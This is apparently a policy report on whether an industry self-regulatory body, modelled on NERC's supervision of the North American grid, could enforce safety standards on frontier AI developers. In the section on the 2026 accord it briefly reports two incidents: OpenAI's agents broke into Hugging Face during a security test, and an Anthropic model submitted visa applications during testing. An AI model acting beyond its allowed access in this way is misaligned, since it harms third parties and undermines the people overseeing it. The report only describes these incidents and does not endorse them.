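# Can an industry self-regulatory organization enforce safety standards for frontier AI developers? The North American power grid as a model

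## What a supervised self-regulatory organization is

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, funded by an industry, that writes and enforces rules for that industry. The companies that run the North American power grid have had to obey one since 2007: the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which works under a federal agency. In 2026 Google, officials in the Trump administration and the head of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Whether such a body could enforce safety standards is a practical question in December 2026, because these companies' safety obligations in the United States are still mostly promises. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House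 to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. The pledges are voluntary, and no one has set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

### Club, agency, or something between

The loosest way to hold an industry to rules is through a voluntary association. In AI, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded in 2023, is one. Its web page *Our mission* lists its aims as identifying best practices and supporting the development of standards, advancing the science of AI safety, and helping companies, governments and researchers share information. Member companies fund the Forum, and their representatives sit on its board. To join, according to the Forum's *Membership* page, a company must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models, show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release, and commit money for at least three years. But a company that dislikes these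 conditions can stay out and keep selling models. As of April, xAI was the only major laboratory that had not joined, according to Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*.

Under direct regulation, by contrast, a government agency writes and enforces the rules itself, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for American nuclear power plants. California's bill SB-1047 originally proposed a new state division with authority to set and enforce standards for AI developers. In 2024, Christopher Covino wrote for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that industry had opposed the bill and legislators had changed it heavily. He thought a federal version had no chance and recommended the grid's arrangement instead.

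A supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) is one that a statute creates or recognizes, with compulsory coverage and a government agency that approves its rules and reviews its penalties. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) describes the organization as registered with the SEC and working under its supervision, but "not part of the government". FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 individuals, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), and in 2025 it barred 187 people from the business and expelled one firm.

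NERC holds the equivalent position for the bulk-power system, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The bulk-power system is the interconnected transmission network and the generation needed to keep it reliable, excluding the local lines that deliver power to homes. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, by two FERC lawyers, First and Faugust (2025), recounts that NERC's planners borrowed heavily from the SEC's model in the late 1990s.

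The usual argument for giving this work to a private body is that it can offer more expertise and speed than a government agency. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn, and argues that an SRO can also revise its rules faster than an agency can. Thomas, an advocate of the model who proposed it for AI in April, concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same freedoms, but says it never has. Readers who expect Congress to start doing so have less reason to prefer an SRO.

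A supervised SRO differs from a voluntary industry association in five ways: companies cannot opt out, the industry funds it, its rules have legal force, violations bring penalties, and a government agency can reject its proposals or order it to act.

| | Frontier Model Forum | FINRA | NERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company stay out? | Yes | Not if it does business as a broker-dealer | Not if it owns, operates or uses the bulk-power system and meets the criteria for registration |
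| Who pays? | Members | Mostly members, through fees that FINRA must file with the SEC | End users of electricity, under a budget that FERC approves |
| Do the rules have legal force? | No | Yes | Yes, in the United States once FERC approves them |
| What can it do to a violator? | It lists no power to punish | Fine, suspend, expel or bar; order restitution | Impose financial and other penalties, subject to FERC's review |
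| What can an agency do to it? | No agency supervises it | The SEC can reject or rewrite its rules | FERC can refuse a standard, change a penalty, or direct NERC to take up a problem |

Funding belongs on this list because it matters who controls the money. The Forum's members fund it too, but a member can leave when its commitment runs out and stop paying. A utility that resents an audit can't put that pressure on NERC, because NERC's charges are compulsory and its budget goes to FERC. Supervision is the feature that an AI organization is most likely to lack. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body in September 2026, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Under that plan, the body might become an unsupervised SRO.

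### The grid's chain of command

In 2005, Congress created the legal role of Electric Reliability Organization (ERO), and FERC certified NERC to fill it the following year. Authority passes down through four levels.

FERC, an independent federal agency that also regulates the interstate transmission of electricity, is at the top. It approves the reliability standards, the rules that grid companies must follow, but does not draft them. The standards have no legal force in the United States until FERC approves them. FERC also approves NERC's budget, bylaws and rules of procedure, and hears appeals against enforcement decisions.

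NERC, one level below FERC, is a non-profit corporation. It develops the standards with industry experts, enforces them, monitors the grid, and publishes assessments of coming risks. It covers the continental United States, much of Canada, and northern Baja California in Mexico. FERC has no power in Canada, where the authorities have made parallel arrangements that recognize NERC.

Six Regional Entities do most of the daily monitoring and enforcement, which NERC delegates to them under agreements that FERC must approve. They are the Midwest Reliability Organization, the Northeast Power Coordinating Council, ReliabilityFirst, SERC Reliability Corporation, Texas Reliability Entity and the Western Electricity Coordinating Council. There were eight at first, but the Florida and Southwest Power Pool bodies have since given up the role. The Regional Entities audit companies, make spot checks, investigate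 disturbances, and receive self-reports from companies that think they may have broken a standard.

The registered entities are at the bottom. They are the companies on NERC's register that must obey its standards, including local distribution companies and the owners of power plants and transmission lines. No company has to follow the whole rulebook, because a company's duties depend on the functions for which it has registered, as Texas RE, the regional body for most of Texas, explains. NERC and First and Faugust both put the number of registered entities at approximately 1,400, but the figure is probably now too low. In May 2026 the American Public Power Association reported that NERC and the Regional Entities had completed a three-year drive to register previously unregistered owners of inverter-based resources, mainly solar, wind and battery plants.

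Violations go through the same chain. FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region* gives the example of a utility that fails to meet a standard on security controls. The Regional Entity assesses how much risk the failure posed. NERC may then impose a financial or other penalty, and it reviews the case before sending it to FERC. FERC can approve the penalty, change it, send it back, or open its own enforcement action.

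An AI version would be much smaller. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members, so it could do without the regional layer, and a supervisor could know each company well. He considers this an advantage over finance, where a fraudster can hide among thousands of brokers. But he admits that each member would have great political influence. An AI developer that disliked its SRO might make up a tenth of the membership and supply much of the expertise, whereas a utility that dislikes NERC is one of 1,400.

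### What the grid standards are for

The standards are meant to prevent cascading failures, not every outage. When a transmission line fails, the power it was carrying immediately shifts to other lines. If those lines are already near their limits, some overload and disconnect, which pushes more power onto the rest. A local fault can then spread across a region faster than operators can respond. In August 2003, a cascading failure cut off power to more than 50 million people in eight American states and parts of Canada and caused about $10 billion in losses, according to First and Faugust.

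A related failure is uncontrolled separation, in which the network breaks into unplanned pieces, each with too much or too little generation. Another is voltage instability, in which the voltage sags and operators cannot restore it.

NERC's standards cover the bulk-power system but not local lines, so a large outage can happen even when every standard is met. In January 2026, Winter Storm Fern left about a million people without power, chiefly because ice brought down trees and local lines. NERC's chief executive told Congress in *Testimony of James B. Robb* (Robb, 2026) that the bulk-power system had stayed stable, with no cascading failures, uncontrolled separation or voltage instability.

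The cascade also gives utilities a selfish reason to want rules. Richard Sergel, NERC's president from 2005 to 2009, described the grid as "only as strong as its weakest link", so every owner has an interest in its neighbors being careful. AI developers aren't connected in this way, and a careless developer's model may do great harm to the public while its rivals lose little or even gain customers. Thomas finds a substitute motive in competition, since companies that bear the cost of a rule want their rivals to bear it too. That may well be enough to get rules written, but it seems a weaker reason to keep them strict, because members could equalize their costs just as well by agreeing on rules that cost everyone little.

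### What a frontier developer is

In this report, a frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. This definition is adequate for discussion but too vague for a statute, and more exact definitions differ considerably in which companies they cover.

The Frontier Model Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms, on common benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities, all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can therefore trail the leader by some months and still qualify, which the Forum intends because it wants members beyond the current leaders. The threshold rises as models improve, without anyone having to amend the definition, but people can dispute which benchmarks count.

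Thomas would initially cover any company maintaining a model trained with 10^26 or more floating point operations (single arithmetic steps). The European Union's AI Act also uses a computing threshold. Such a threshold is easy to apply, but, as Thomas acknowledges, it measures the scale of training and only loosely tracks what a model can do. A developer that achieved the same abilities with less computation than the threshold would not be covered. He would have the supervising agency update the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability. He would keep that power away from the SRO because its members could set the boundary to suit themselves. Anthropic has proposed a third approach, a combination of financial triggers that apply to the company as a whole.

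Voluntary schemes avoid the problem by covering only the companies that choose to join, so coverage varies from one scheme to the next. The Forum's six members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only four of them signed the White House accord. The other two signatories are SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and Nvidia, which is known mainly for its chips.

### What "enforce" involves

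Thomas finds enforcement the least developed part of the AI proposals. There is rough agreement, he writes, that models should meet standards before release, but the proposals do not describe who would check or what would happen when a developer broke or contested a ruling. Part of the difficulty is that "enforcement" covers five separate jobs.

1. Authority over the firm. The SRO needs power over a company whether or not that company agrees. On the grid this comes from the 2005 statute, which gives FERC jurisdiction over "all users, owners and operators" of the bulk-power system.
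2. A rule clear enough to break. An inspector has to be able to look at what a company did and conclude that it failed. The "robust internal controls" that Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes from the September accord would be hard to violate provably. A pledge to hire an auditor by December 31 is easy to check.
3. Detection. Somebody has to find out. FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations of firms in 2025 and worked on more than 6,500 others, or investigations, that it had some specific cause to open. The Regional Entities rely on audits and spot checks, and also on companies reporting themselves.
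4. A consequence. The violation has to cost the company something it would rather keep, such as money or the right to operate. Penalties under the grid statute can exceed $1 million per violation per day.
5. Correction. The company has to repair the fault and keep it repaired. A fine paid while the fault remains has protected nobody, which is why FERC's oversight extends to the repairs as well as the penalties.

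A regime can have some of these and still fail. The grid had written standards in 2003, but investigators found that companies had violated them and that the violations had contributed directly to that year's blackout. At the time, NERC could use only peer pressure to make companies comply.

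## How the grid's voluntary rules became law

For almost forty years, the companies that ran the grid had little more than peer pressure to hold one another to their rules. In 1962, before NERC existed, utilities and their operating staff formed an informal committee that wrote voluntary "operating guides" for companies with connected networks. *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events* (Hauer and Dagle, 1999) begins its survey of major North American outages with the Northeast blackout of November 9 and 10, 1965. That blackout affected 30 million customers, according to figures from Chairman Pete Domenici in *Blackout in the Northeast and Midwest* (2004), the record of a Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources hearing on the 2003 blackout.

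Utilities founded the National Electric Reliability Council, which became NERC, in 1968, following recommendations from the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor. The Council kept the committee's voluntary method. Member organizations submitted their own criteria, the Council developed common ones from them, and companies chose whether to comply. First and Faugust describe the system as relying entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. In 1980, NERC's engineers were still discussing whether to frame the criteria as rules for everyone or let each region adopt them by consensus.

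### Why monopolies watched their neighbors

*Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, by Macey, Welton and Wiseman, gives three reasons why peer pressure had a fair chance of working while every utility was a regulated monopoly. A monopoly could recover the cost of a reliability investment from its customers and earn a generous return, so caution was profitable. It also had reason to watch neighboring utilities, since their failures could spread to its own system. Finally, regulators knew which company to blame for an outage.

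On this account, industries police themselves best when the companies are few, similar and dependent on each other. Companies can depend on each other even without a physical connection like the grid. Nuclear operators also monitor each other, because one catastrophic accident anywhere could ruin the business for all of them. If AI developers have a common interest of this kind, it is closer to that of nuclear operators than to that of grid companies.

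Macey and colleagues warn that the lines of accountability may never have been as neat as the industry claimed when it was lobbying for a private regulator. Some evidence supports their doubt. James Glotfelty, the US director of the task force that investigated the 2003 blackout, told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that experts had made recommendations after every major blackout since 1965, and that the industry had not sufficiently carried them out or kept them up. Monopolies ran the grid for most of that period. Peer pressure seems to have been enough to get utilities to agree on sound practice, but less effective at making them spend money on it once memories of the last blackout had faded.

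### What competition changed

In the 1990s the electricity business opened to competition. Independent companies could build power plants and sell their output over transmission lines that belonged to the old monopolies. This weakened companies' reasons to follow the voluntary rules. An independent generator has no captive customers to bill for a reliability investment. Making the investment raises its costs, so grid operators call on its plant less often, as Macey and colleagues point out. There were also more companies to watch, some of them unregulated.

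The rules became commercially important because a limit on how much power a line may carry also limits who can sell across it. Grid operators relieve overloaded lines by cutting back scheduled deliveries. In the summer of 2000, these cuts rose 354% in the Southeast from the year before, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Reliability compliance up in 2000, NERC says* (2001). FERC asked whether the cuts were hindering competition, and NERC began examining whether they were fair. A company has reason to be suspicious when a competitor asks it to hold back for the good of the grid, whereas a monopoly could take such a request at face value.

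Western utilities gave up on the voluntary system early. Two widespread outages hit the Western grid in 1996. The following February, the board of the Western Systems Coordinating Council, the region's voluntary reliability association, called for mandatory rules, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *WSCC Endorses Mandatory Protocols* (1997). Its chair, Jan Packwood of Idaho Power, said the voluntary structure was "no longer viable in this new era of competition".

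Two national groups called for enforceable rules. An Energy Department task force, which began work in January 1997 and represented all the major segments of the industry, concluded that a more competitive market needed rules that were mandatory and enforceable. Fifteen of the 28 recommendations in its final report, of September 1998, were steps to turn NERC into a self-regulatory organization. NERC's own panel had reported in December 1997. It wanted an organization with power to set, measure and enforce standards, independent governance, and federal oversight, while keeping self-regulation for its technical competence. Because of competition, the panel also asked for "unquestioned impartiality". First and Faugust recount that within about a year NERC had a new corporate design, a model for an independent board, a process for drafting standards and a plan for enforcement, and lacked only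 the legal power to use them.

### Fines by contract in the West

In 1999, before Congress acted, members of the Western council began signing contracts that bound them to pay fines for breaking reliability rules. This arrangement, called the Reliability Management System, is the grid's best test of enforcement without a dedicated statute. It is also the nearest precedent for a standards body that AI companies might set up on their own.

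The Arizona utility Salt River Project signed the Western Systems Coordinating Council's *Reliability Management System Agreement* on June 18, 1999. It promised to meet the council's criteria and to pay any sanction for failing to. It also promised, where the law allowed, to put the same duties into every new agreement connecting a power plant to its system. A generator that wanted a new connection therefore had to accept the rules, and the council did not have to recruit each one itself.

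The council picked 17 criteria that it considered critical and for which it could measure compliance, such as how much reserve generation a company kept ready. It introduced them in three phases. Before each phase it collected data for a trial period without fining anyone, so that members could object to criteria that were unclear or unsuitable.

A letter from the Department of Justice describes how enforcement was to work. Companies would send operating data to the council, whose staff would look for violations and sort them into four levels of seriousness. A first minor violation would bring only a letter. Repeated or more serious violations would bring fines of $1,000 to $10,000, or 0.1 to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, whichever was greater. A company could appeal to a committee with one member from each of seven groups, including independent generators, power marketers and regulators, then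 go to dispute resolution, and finally to FERC or the courts.

Government agencies also had a role in the scheme. An agreement among competitors to punish one another risks an antitrust case, so the council asked the Department of Justice for an assurance that it did not intend to bring one. FERC reviewed the contracts under its existing authority over utility rates. In Canada, the British Columbia Utilities Commission's *Order Number G-73-99* (1999) approved BC Hydro's participation. An AI scheme could seek the same antitrust assurance, but no American agency has a comparable general authority over AI developers' contracts.

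By February 2004, 23 of the 33 control areas in the West had joined. (A control area is a zone in which one operator keeps generation and demand in balance.) Those 23 accounted for about 88% of the region's demand and 81% of its generation. Two of them had written the rules into their tariffs, which bound another 117 owners of power plants. Fines ranged from $1,000 to several hundred thousand dollars.

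Louise McCarren, the council's chief executive, called the system "an unprecedented success" in her written answers to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. She thought that having to report their data was a constant reminder to companies to comply. But her council ran the system, and she could document only participation and fines, not a fall in the number of outages. Better evidence of success is that eight of the criteria later became federal standards.

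Ten control areas refused to sign, among them Seattle City Light, Puget Sound Energy, Portland General Electric and the Sacramento Municipal Utility District. The council kept collecting data from the companies that stayed out. It sent them letters stating the fines they would have owed, until four control areas and two other companies asked it to stop. McCarren conceded that companies had limited incentives to join. Senator Jeff Bingaman asked her whether FERC could order them to join, and she said it could not, though it had "the power of persuasion".

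Those that did sign could leave for any reason on a year's notice, or on 15 days' notice if the council adopted a new or revised rule that would hurt them. The second exit seems to me the more serious weakness, because it meant the council could never tighten a rule on a member determined to resist.

So contracts can produce real fines and cover most of an industry. They can also cross borders. McCarren noted that contracts bound the Canadian companies that signed them, which no American statute could do. But contracts did not bring in the last fifth of the industry, and a system where any weak member can endanger the rest needs everyone.

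### Bills that kept failing

Meanwhile, NERC was asking Congress for a statute. The first drafts, in 1998, ran into disputes over how much authority the regions should have and how to divide oversight between the states and the federal government. NERC, its stakeholders and the Energy Department merged the competing drafts into one, and NERC's board approved the text on February 1, 1999. According to First and Faugust, its supporters included associations of public, investor-owned and cooperative utilities, large industrial customers, and Enron. Several bills over the next few years contained the text, but none became law.

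Congress came closest to passing a reliability law before the blackout in June 2000, when the Senate passed a standalone bill that Slade Gorton of Washington had proposed after the Western outages. The House held it up. Sponsors then put the provisions into comprehensive energy bills, and the Senate passed them twice more, most recently in July 2003, a few weeks before the blackout.

The larger bills drew opponents who did not object to grid standards. A version that House and Senate negotiators agreed on in 2003 would have protected producers of MTBE, a gasoline additive, from liability, and many senators would not accept that protection. Others fought over regional transmission organizations and who should pay for new lines. Maria Cantwell, Gorton's successor, told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that colleagues were holding the reliability provisions hostage to get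 other legislation. Domenici replied that perhaps ten other provisions in the bill were very important too. The reliability provisions' popularity was part of the problem, because it gave the larger bill's sponsors a reason not to let them pass separately.

While it waited, NERC ran a trial compliance program with 57 measurements. It recorded 681 violations in 2000 and calculated fines for them that nobody had to pay. Overall compliance was about 90%, but many companies did not know that the rules applied to them, and others could avoid the program because the regional councils had no authority over them. NERC also admitted, the Oil & Gas Journal reported, that it could hardly judge whether its simulated fines were large enough to induce compliance when it could not levy any.

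### August 14, 2003

The cascade that cut off power to more than 50 million people started in northeastern Ohio, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy. The grid lost 62,000 megawatts, about three times the loss in 1965. Domenici put the cost at about $5 billion, half of First and Faugust's figure.

That November, a joint US-Canadian task force reported in its interim findings that FirstEnergy had not known the state of its own system and had let trees grow too close to its lines, and that the regional organizations meant to help diagnose trouble had failed to do so. One of these was the Midwest Independent Transmission System Operator, which coordinated reliability across parts of 15 states. It depended heavily on local companies to tell it what was happening, and its computer model of the network was not yet stable enough to use as a main tool. It had not tried contracts like the West's,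 and its president did not know whether its members would sign them.

The task force counted violations of NERC's voluntary rules among the causes, along with equipment and software failures and human decisions. NERC reached the same conclusion in its own investigation and also faulted its monitoring, which had not caught the violations in time. It had been auditing new control areas but had exempted existing ones.

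Self-assessment could not replace audits. In October 2003, two months after the blackout, NERC asked all 168 control areas and reliability coordinators (the organizations that watch over several control areas at once) to check their practices against its standards. Of the 166 that replied, almost all reported compliance. NERC's president, Michehl Gent, told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that NERC would from then on audit all of them every three years.

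Gent also believed that the blackout would not have happened if Congress had passed the legislation when NERC first proposed it. I discount this because he was asking for the powers himself, and because fines alone would not have fixed some of the faults NERC found. For example, control areas had interpreted their responsibilities differently, and fines would not have clarified ambiguous rules. McCarren and the Midwest operator's president claimed more modestly that binding standards would make such blackouts less likely.

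The findings also do not settle the argument about competition, because they show that voluntary rules had failed but do not link FirstEnergy's overgrown trees to competitive pressure. NERC found that studies of earlier large blackouts had already identified deficiencies in tree-trimming, operator training and monitoring tools. Competition may well have weakened peer pressure, as the panels of 1997 and 1998 expected, but that pressure had never been strong enough to fix those problems.

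### From the blackout to binding rules

In February 2004, six months after the blackout, Congress was still deadlocked. Gent could punish violations only by disclosing them, and he worried that companies would turn to other things as memory of the blackout faded. Congress passed the Energy Policy Act on August 8, 2005. First and Faugust describe its reliability section as NERC's consensus text, almost word for word.

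FERC issued its rules for carrying out that section, Order No. 672, on February 3, 2006, and certified NERC later that year. Of the 107 standards NERC had proposed, FERC (2007) made 83 binding in Order No. 693, issued on March 16. They took effect that June across the United States, except in Alaska and Hawaii.

At the same time, FERC brought the West's contracts into the new system. Its *Order Approving Regional Reliability Standards for the Western Interconnection and Directing Modifications* (2007), dated June 8, made eight of the contract criteria law in the American part of the Western grid, including for utilities that had declined to sign a contract. Some utilities had complained that the sanctions did not match NERC's and might be used against competitors. FERC approved the standards anyway and ordered the council to revise them when it wrote permanent replacements.

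Nine and a half years passed between the NERC panel's recommendation and the first enforceable standards. Congress took more than seven and a half of those years to pass the Act. FERC and NERC then needed only 22 months, but NERC already had a staff, a rulebook and several years of practice at counting violations. A new AI regulator would have little of this when its statute passed, so it would probably take longer.

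### Whether it took a disaster

People usually conclude from this history that the design was ready years earlier and that the blackout won it enough votes to pass. First and Faugust similarly credit the blackout with the political momentum that finally got the legislation through. The order of events fits this account, since every bill before August 2003 failed and one passed two years later.

The votes are weaker evidence that the blackout led to the law. The Senate had approved the reliability provisions three times before the blackout. Congress lacked a larger bill that both chambers could accept, and the blackout did not quickly produce one. A single case can't rule out that the energy bill, with the grid provisions in it, would have passed in 2005 or soon after even without the blackout.

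Earlier blackouts had also failed to produce mandatory rules. The 1965 blackout led to a voluntary council. The Western outages of 1996 led to contracts that companies could decline and to a Senate bill that died in the House. When the 2003 blackout happened, a finished legislative text had existed for four years, and most of the industry had agreed to it before anyone was looking for a company to blame. The blackout probably helped it pass, but if NERC and the utilities had still been arguing over the draft, as they were in 1998, Congress might have spent the next two years on that argument or settled for something weaker.

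## What AI developers have promised and what bodies are proposed

Frontier developers have given governments written safety promises since 2023. Nobody can fine a company for ignoring these promises, so they have about the same standing as the utilities' operating guides before 2005. But researchers have begun to check how well the companies keep their promises.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

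In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) lists the commitments. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to look for dangerous abilities (red-teaming), to share what they learned about risks, and to guard their models' weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a copy. They also promised to pay outsiders for reporting flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The last two commitments were to research the risks to society and to work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

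The original commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, so a company that stayed behind the leaders could have argued that they didn't apply to it. When the second group of companies signed, the White House changed the commitments to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

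At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies made a bolder promise. They agreed to define the point at which a model's risks "would be deemed intolerable", and not to build or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published one. It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework, but nobody can check in advance whether it would abandon a profitable model.

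Companies are still signing pledges. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (December 4, 2026), LaCasse reported that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others had agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles" on developing AI responsibly. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with British-American relations, drafted them after King Charles III met developers in Scotland.

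### How well the companies kept their word

Wang and colleagues checked whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments to the White House. The commitments were too vague to score as written, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. One indicator was whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. The researchers accepted only evidence that the company itself had published by December 31, 2024, and disregarded leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 75.6% of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

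The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, Nvidia 50%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, 13.3%.

Companies did best on promises that required little of them. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises those models. The labeling of AI-generated content had the highest average of the eight commitments, 92.2%, but half the companies made no audio or image models, and many of those companies passed by default. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%.

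Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that figure does not match its scores for individual companies.) On rewarding outsiders who report flaws, the average was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero.

The results on information sharing are the most useful for judging an industry body. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. That institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, but an industry body that checked only membership would have rated all 16 companies fully compliant.

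These scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights, so the security scores could be too low. Other scores are probably generous, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also acted against the commitment. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

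The study also can't show that the commitments changed anyone's behavior, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. For the same reason, it can't show that membership in the Frontier Model Forum raised companies' scores. The Forum's six members took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else, but other differences could explain the gap. The members are among the largest developers, the commitments suited their business better than that of a company like Salesforce, and all six had signed in the first round.

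Wang and colleagues blame much of the uncertainty on the design of the commitments. The White House did not assign anyone to monitor the companies or ask the companies to report on what they had done. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as compliance, suit the kind of company that signs them, and let the public verify the results, for example through a report after six months.

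A second assessment, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), rated several ways of governing AI on six dimensions and classed the developers' voluntary commitments as "failing" on four and "strained" on two. These ratings are judgments, but the structural facts behind them are hard to dispute. Each developer defines safety for itself, tests itself, interprets the results, and can rewrite its policy without anyone else's approval. The paper also cites a finding by METR, a research non-profit, that the developers' policies have no common threshold for a dangerous capability. An inspector would therefore need a different rulebook for each developer, and two developers could both keep their promises while running very different risks.

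### The Joint Commitment

In 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, during a security test. The breach set off a new push for safety rules. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. Five of the six had also signed the 2023 commitments and averaged about 71% in Wang and colleagues' scoring.

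The accord contains four commitments, which originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by Stan and by The Jerusalem Post in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| What each company promised in September | What it agreed to in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking into systems | Announce a roadmap and timeline by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
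| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that faults get fixed | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives the auditors' reports | "Aim" to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027, to review compliance |

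The accord carries no penalties. According to Duball, the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad uses of AI. None of them is a safety regulator, and he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices companies' deceptive claims. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start".

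The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in some ways. It is shorter, it concerns a handful of frontier companies, and on January 1 anyone who can see the contracts will know whether each company has hired an auditor. If the contracts aren't public, the public will have to rely on the companies' word.

The accord is weaker on what auditors check. They assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so a developer with lax controls could pass if they worked as designed. Companies must also set minimum standards, but these are internal and are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. On the grid, by contrast, an auditor from a Regional Entity checks a utility against standards that apply to every company with the same function.

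The task force that negotiated the dates, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, could become something like a supervisor. Its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, knows how FINRA is supervised because he used to head the SEC. But no statute lets the task force approve the companies' standards or punish a company that misses a deadline.

### Existing law and informal control

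Some duties are already law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models when they release them, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. All three laws provide for fines. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that legislation now draws on and refers to the frameworks that companies first published voluntarily. In California, a company that breaks its own framework can therefore break the law, although it still writes most of the framework's content. Duball reports that a lawsuit against OpenAI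 over the Hugging Face breach cites the California act.

The federal government has meanwhile gained some control over releases without a licensing law. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. The government has not published its rules, so developers can't easily find out what it expects, and smaller laboratories were unhappy about this in August (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller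 AI labs aren’t happy*). In October the task force also told developers to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the line "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

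The government has shown that it can stop a release, a power few of the proposals for an industry body spell out. But a company can't learn much from that power if it doesn't know which rule it would break. NERC's standards are public, and a utility can contest a penalty before FERC.

### Proposals for a standards body

Covino's 2024 article for CEPA, the earliest of the current proposals, recommended NERC's arrangement for AI. He suggested building the new body from the Frontier Model Forum and developers' existing safety promises. Congress would create or designate a "technically competent" agency to oversee it, and civil society would have a say. He thought this was politically possible because Republicans had sponsored a bill, with industry support, for a similar body to write cybersecurity standards for water utilities. He expected that AI companies would prefer no rules but might come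 to see self-regulation as the lesser evil. He also warned that nobody was ready for it yet, and that self-regulation of the grid had taken decades to develop.

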